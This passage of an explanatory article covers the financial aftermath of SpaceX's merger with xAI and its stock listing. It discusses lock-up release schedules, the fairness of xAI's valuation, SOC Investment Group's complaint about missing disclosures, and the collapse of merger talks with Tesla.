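The June gains were unrealized because SpaceX's existing shareholders had agreed to a lock-up, a period after the listing when they could not sell their shares. Companies use lock-ups to stop early investors from selling too many shares at once. The lock-up lasted 180 days for most holders, but SpaceX let them sell some of their shares earlier.

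| When | Part of the holding released |
|---|---|
| After second-quarter results, in August | 20%, or 30% if the stock had done well enough |
| 20 August, 9 September, 24 September, 9 October and 24 October | 7% each time |
| After third-quarter results | 28% |
| After trading closes on 8 December | the remaining 17%, or 7% after a larger August release |

The larger August release required the stock to close at $175.50 or more, 30% above the listing price, on at least five of the ten trading days up to the results. Carter (2026) confirmed 8 December as the date of the final release in *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*.

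The lock-up also banned hedging, such as short selling or buying options that pay out if the stock falls. A Series E investor who thought in June that $192.50 was too high could not sell at that price or use a hedge to lock it in.

Some investors may have to wait longer to sell. Several shareholders agreed to keep certain shares until after SpaceX reports its results for the second quarter of 2027, though they can sell some of them from early that year. Musk cannot sell any of his shares for 366 days.

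Being allowed to sell did not guarantee the Series E investors a good price. The 180-day lock-up covered about 4.7 billion shares, more than eight times as many as SpaceX sold in the listing. The former Series E shares made up about 4% of these, so their holders were competing for buyers with a much larger group, many of whom had paid far less and could still profit at a lower price.

SpaceX reserved up to 5% of the shares in the listing for employees and people its executives chose, who could include business partners, friends and family. These buyers had no lock-up, so they could buy at $135 and sell on the first day. If they bought the full allocation, their shares gained about $725 million by the first close. The investors who had financed xAI five months earlier were still locked up.

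### Was $75.46 a fair price for xAI?

The merger is weak evidence that xAI was worth $250 billion, because Musk controlled both companies and no other bidder had to judge that price.

Morgan Stanley advised SpaceX on the purchase. Its affiliates then helped provide the bridge loan that repaid xAI's debts, and the bank helped lead the listing. A bank that hopes for more work from a client has a reason not to oppose a deal the client's chief executive wants, though this does not show that Morgan Stanley's advice was poor.

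An exchange of shares is fair if the two companies are valued correctly relative to each other. If xAI was worth a quarter as much as SpaceX, each side's shareholders received the right proportion of the combined company, even if both companies were overvalued by half.

Some evidence suggests that the terms were not especially generous to xAI. The value of outstanding stock options in SpaceX's accounts implies a share price of about $85 at the end of 2025, adjusted for the split. The merger valued SpaceX at $105.32 a share, about 24% more, but kept xAI at the price of its last round. At $85, each Series E share would have become about 0.89 SpaceX shares instead of 0.7165, so xAI's owners received about a fifth less stock than they would have at that price.

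xAI and X brought in about 17% of the merged companies' combined 2025 revenue, not far below their 20% share of the merger value. Their revenue was $3.2 billion, and PitchBook's growth forecasts imply about $15.5 billion for SpaceX's space and Starlink businesses. But xAI was losing billions, while SpaceX's other businesses together made an operating profit.

By June the outlook for xAI's revenue had improved. PitchBook forecast that AI infrastructure would bring in $16.3 billion in 2026 and X another $1.6 billion, together almost half of SpaceX's revenue. Most of the growth would come from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. But some of the improvement was due to SpaceX's heavy spending on expanding the data centers after the merger.

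The listing was a better test of the combined company's value, since outside investors paid $75 billion in cash for its shares. It did not establish what xAI alone was worth, because nobody could buy xAI separately. The listing price was above PitchBook's valuation range.

### SOC's complaint about missing disclosures

SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to labor unions, argued that buyers in the listing had not received enough information about xAI. It wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 16 June, four days after trading began, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

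SOC said the June prospectus did not mention that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March. The prospectus also left out Musk's statement in March that xAI was being rebuilt "from the foundations up". SOC argued that these events should have led SpaceX to consider an impairment test, which checks whether a company's assets are still worth the amount recorded in its accounts. If they are worth less, the company has to record a loss.

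The complaint about the departures is convincing. The departures were already in the news, but investors rely on a prospectus to collect the important facts in one place, and the people who build the models are a large part of an AI developer's value. SpaceX did warn that it was changing personnel and reorganizing its AI business, but readers could not have learned from that warning that nearly all the founders had left.

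The impairment argument is weaker, at least as a way to find out whether SpaceX overpaid. Under American accounting rules, a buyer generally records the other company's assets at their existing book values when one person controls both companies. SpaceX therefore did not record xAI as a $250 billion asset, and its accounts might not show a loss even if xAI was worth far less than that. An impairment test could still reveal problems with particular assets, such as data centers or those still on the books from Musk's purchase of Twitter.

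SOC was already a critic of SpaceX's governance, but it owned no stock in the company from which it could profit. The SEC declined to comment on the company, and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Government.

Most of the departures SOC's complaint describes came after the merger, so the complaint concerns what buyers knew in June more than what xAI was worth in February. If the missing information kept the listing price too high, the Series E investors gained on paper at the new shareholders' expense.

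### Did SpaceX's shareholders carry xAI's losses?

SpaceX's previous owners held about 80% of the combined company after the merger, so they effectively bore about $2.0 billion of the AI segment's $2.5 billion operating loss in the first quarter of 2026. With xAI and X included, SpaceX's accounts show a net loss of $4.9 billion for 2025, compared with a profit of $0.8 billion for 2024.

A mistake in xAI's valuation would shift value between SpaceX's previous owners and xAI's former owners, including the Series E investors. Suppose SpaceX was worth $1 trillion, as the merger assumed, but xAI was worth only $150 billion. The combined company would be worth $1.15 trillion. xAI's former owners would hold a fifth of that, or $230 billion, which is $80 billion more than they brought in. SpaceX's previous owners would hold $920 billion, or $80 billion less than before. If xAI was instead worth $350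 billion, its former owners would lose $80 billion and SpaceX's previous owners would gain it.

Many investors, including Fidelity, Baron Capital and Valor, owned shares in both xAI and SpaceX, so they partly recovered on one holding what they lost on the other. Shareholders who owned only SpaceX had the strongest complaint. They included employees who had taken part of their pay in its stock and had never chosen to invest in a chatbot or a social network.

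SpaceX probably acquired most of the Series E cash unspent when it took over xAI, and the data centers soon brought in rent. By the autumn SpaceX had posted its first profit as a public company, according to The Straits Times. The early losses therefore do not prove that buying xAI was a mistake, though SpaceX's smaller shareholders had little say in whether to take the risk.

They also have little chance of challenging it in court. SpaceX, like Tesla, requires 3% ownership to bring a derivative suit, which is about $53 billion at the listing price. Of the directors and major holders in SpaceX's ownership table, only Musk and Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, own that much, and both were connected to the buyer and to xAI.

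### Why did the merger talks with Tesla fail?

On 7 December 2026, SpaceX and Tesla announced that they had ended talks about a merger that would have changed the former Series E investors' holdings again. The companies said they could not agree on the price and other terms, according to ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026). SpaceX dissolved its negotiating committee and said it would continue with its "stand-alone strategy".

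Rao and Hoffman (2026) reported in *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* that Musk had argued a merger would help the companies cooperate on chip design, robotics and software. The companies were already building a chip factory together in Texas. Both boards set up special committees to negotiate. Musk stayed out of the talks because of his conflict of interest, but said publicly that he thought a merger was a good idea.

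The obstacle seems to have been the premium SpaceX would pay over Tesla's market value. Investors and advisers expected Tesla's shareholders to want about 20%, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026). The analyst Dan Ives thought a deal would have to value Tesla above $475 a share.

A premium of that size would have been expensive for SpaceX's shareholders, including former Series E investors. In June, Tully estimated that a merger at market prices would give Tesla's shareholders about 45% of the combined company. A 20% premium would raise their share to 49.5%. SpaceX's shareholders would then own 50.5% of a company to which they had contributed 55% of the value, a loss of about 8% unless the merger itself made the businesses more valuable.

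Stock traders reacted as if SpaceX had avoided an expensive purchase. Before trading opened on 7 December, SpaceX's shares rose about 2%, while Tesla's fell more than 8%.

The talks also show why Musk could combine SpaceX with xAI more easily than with Tesla. Tesla has a daily market price, and its shareholders would have had to approve the deal. Musk has only about 20% of their votes, compared with about 82% at SpaceX after the listing. Regulators would also have examined a merger closely, because Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai and SpaceX does sensitive work for the American government.

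Neither company has ruled out trying again. For now, the Series E investors own part of a company that has rockets, satellites, X and Grok, but not Tesla's car business.
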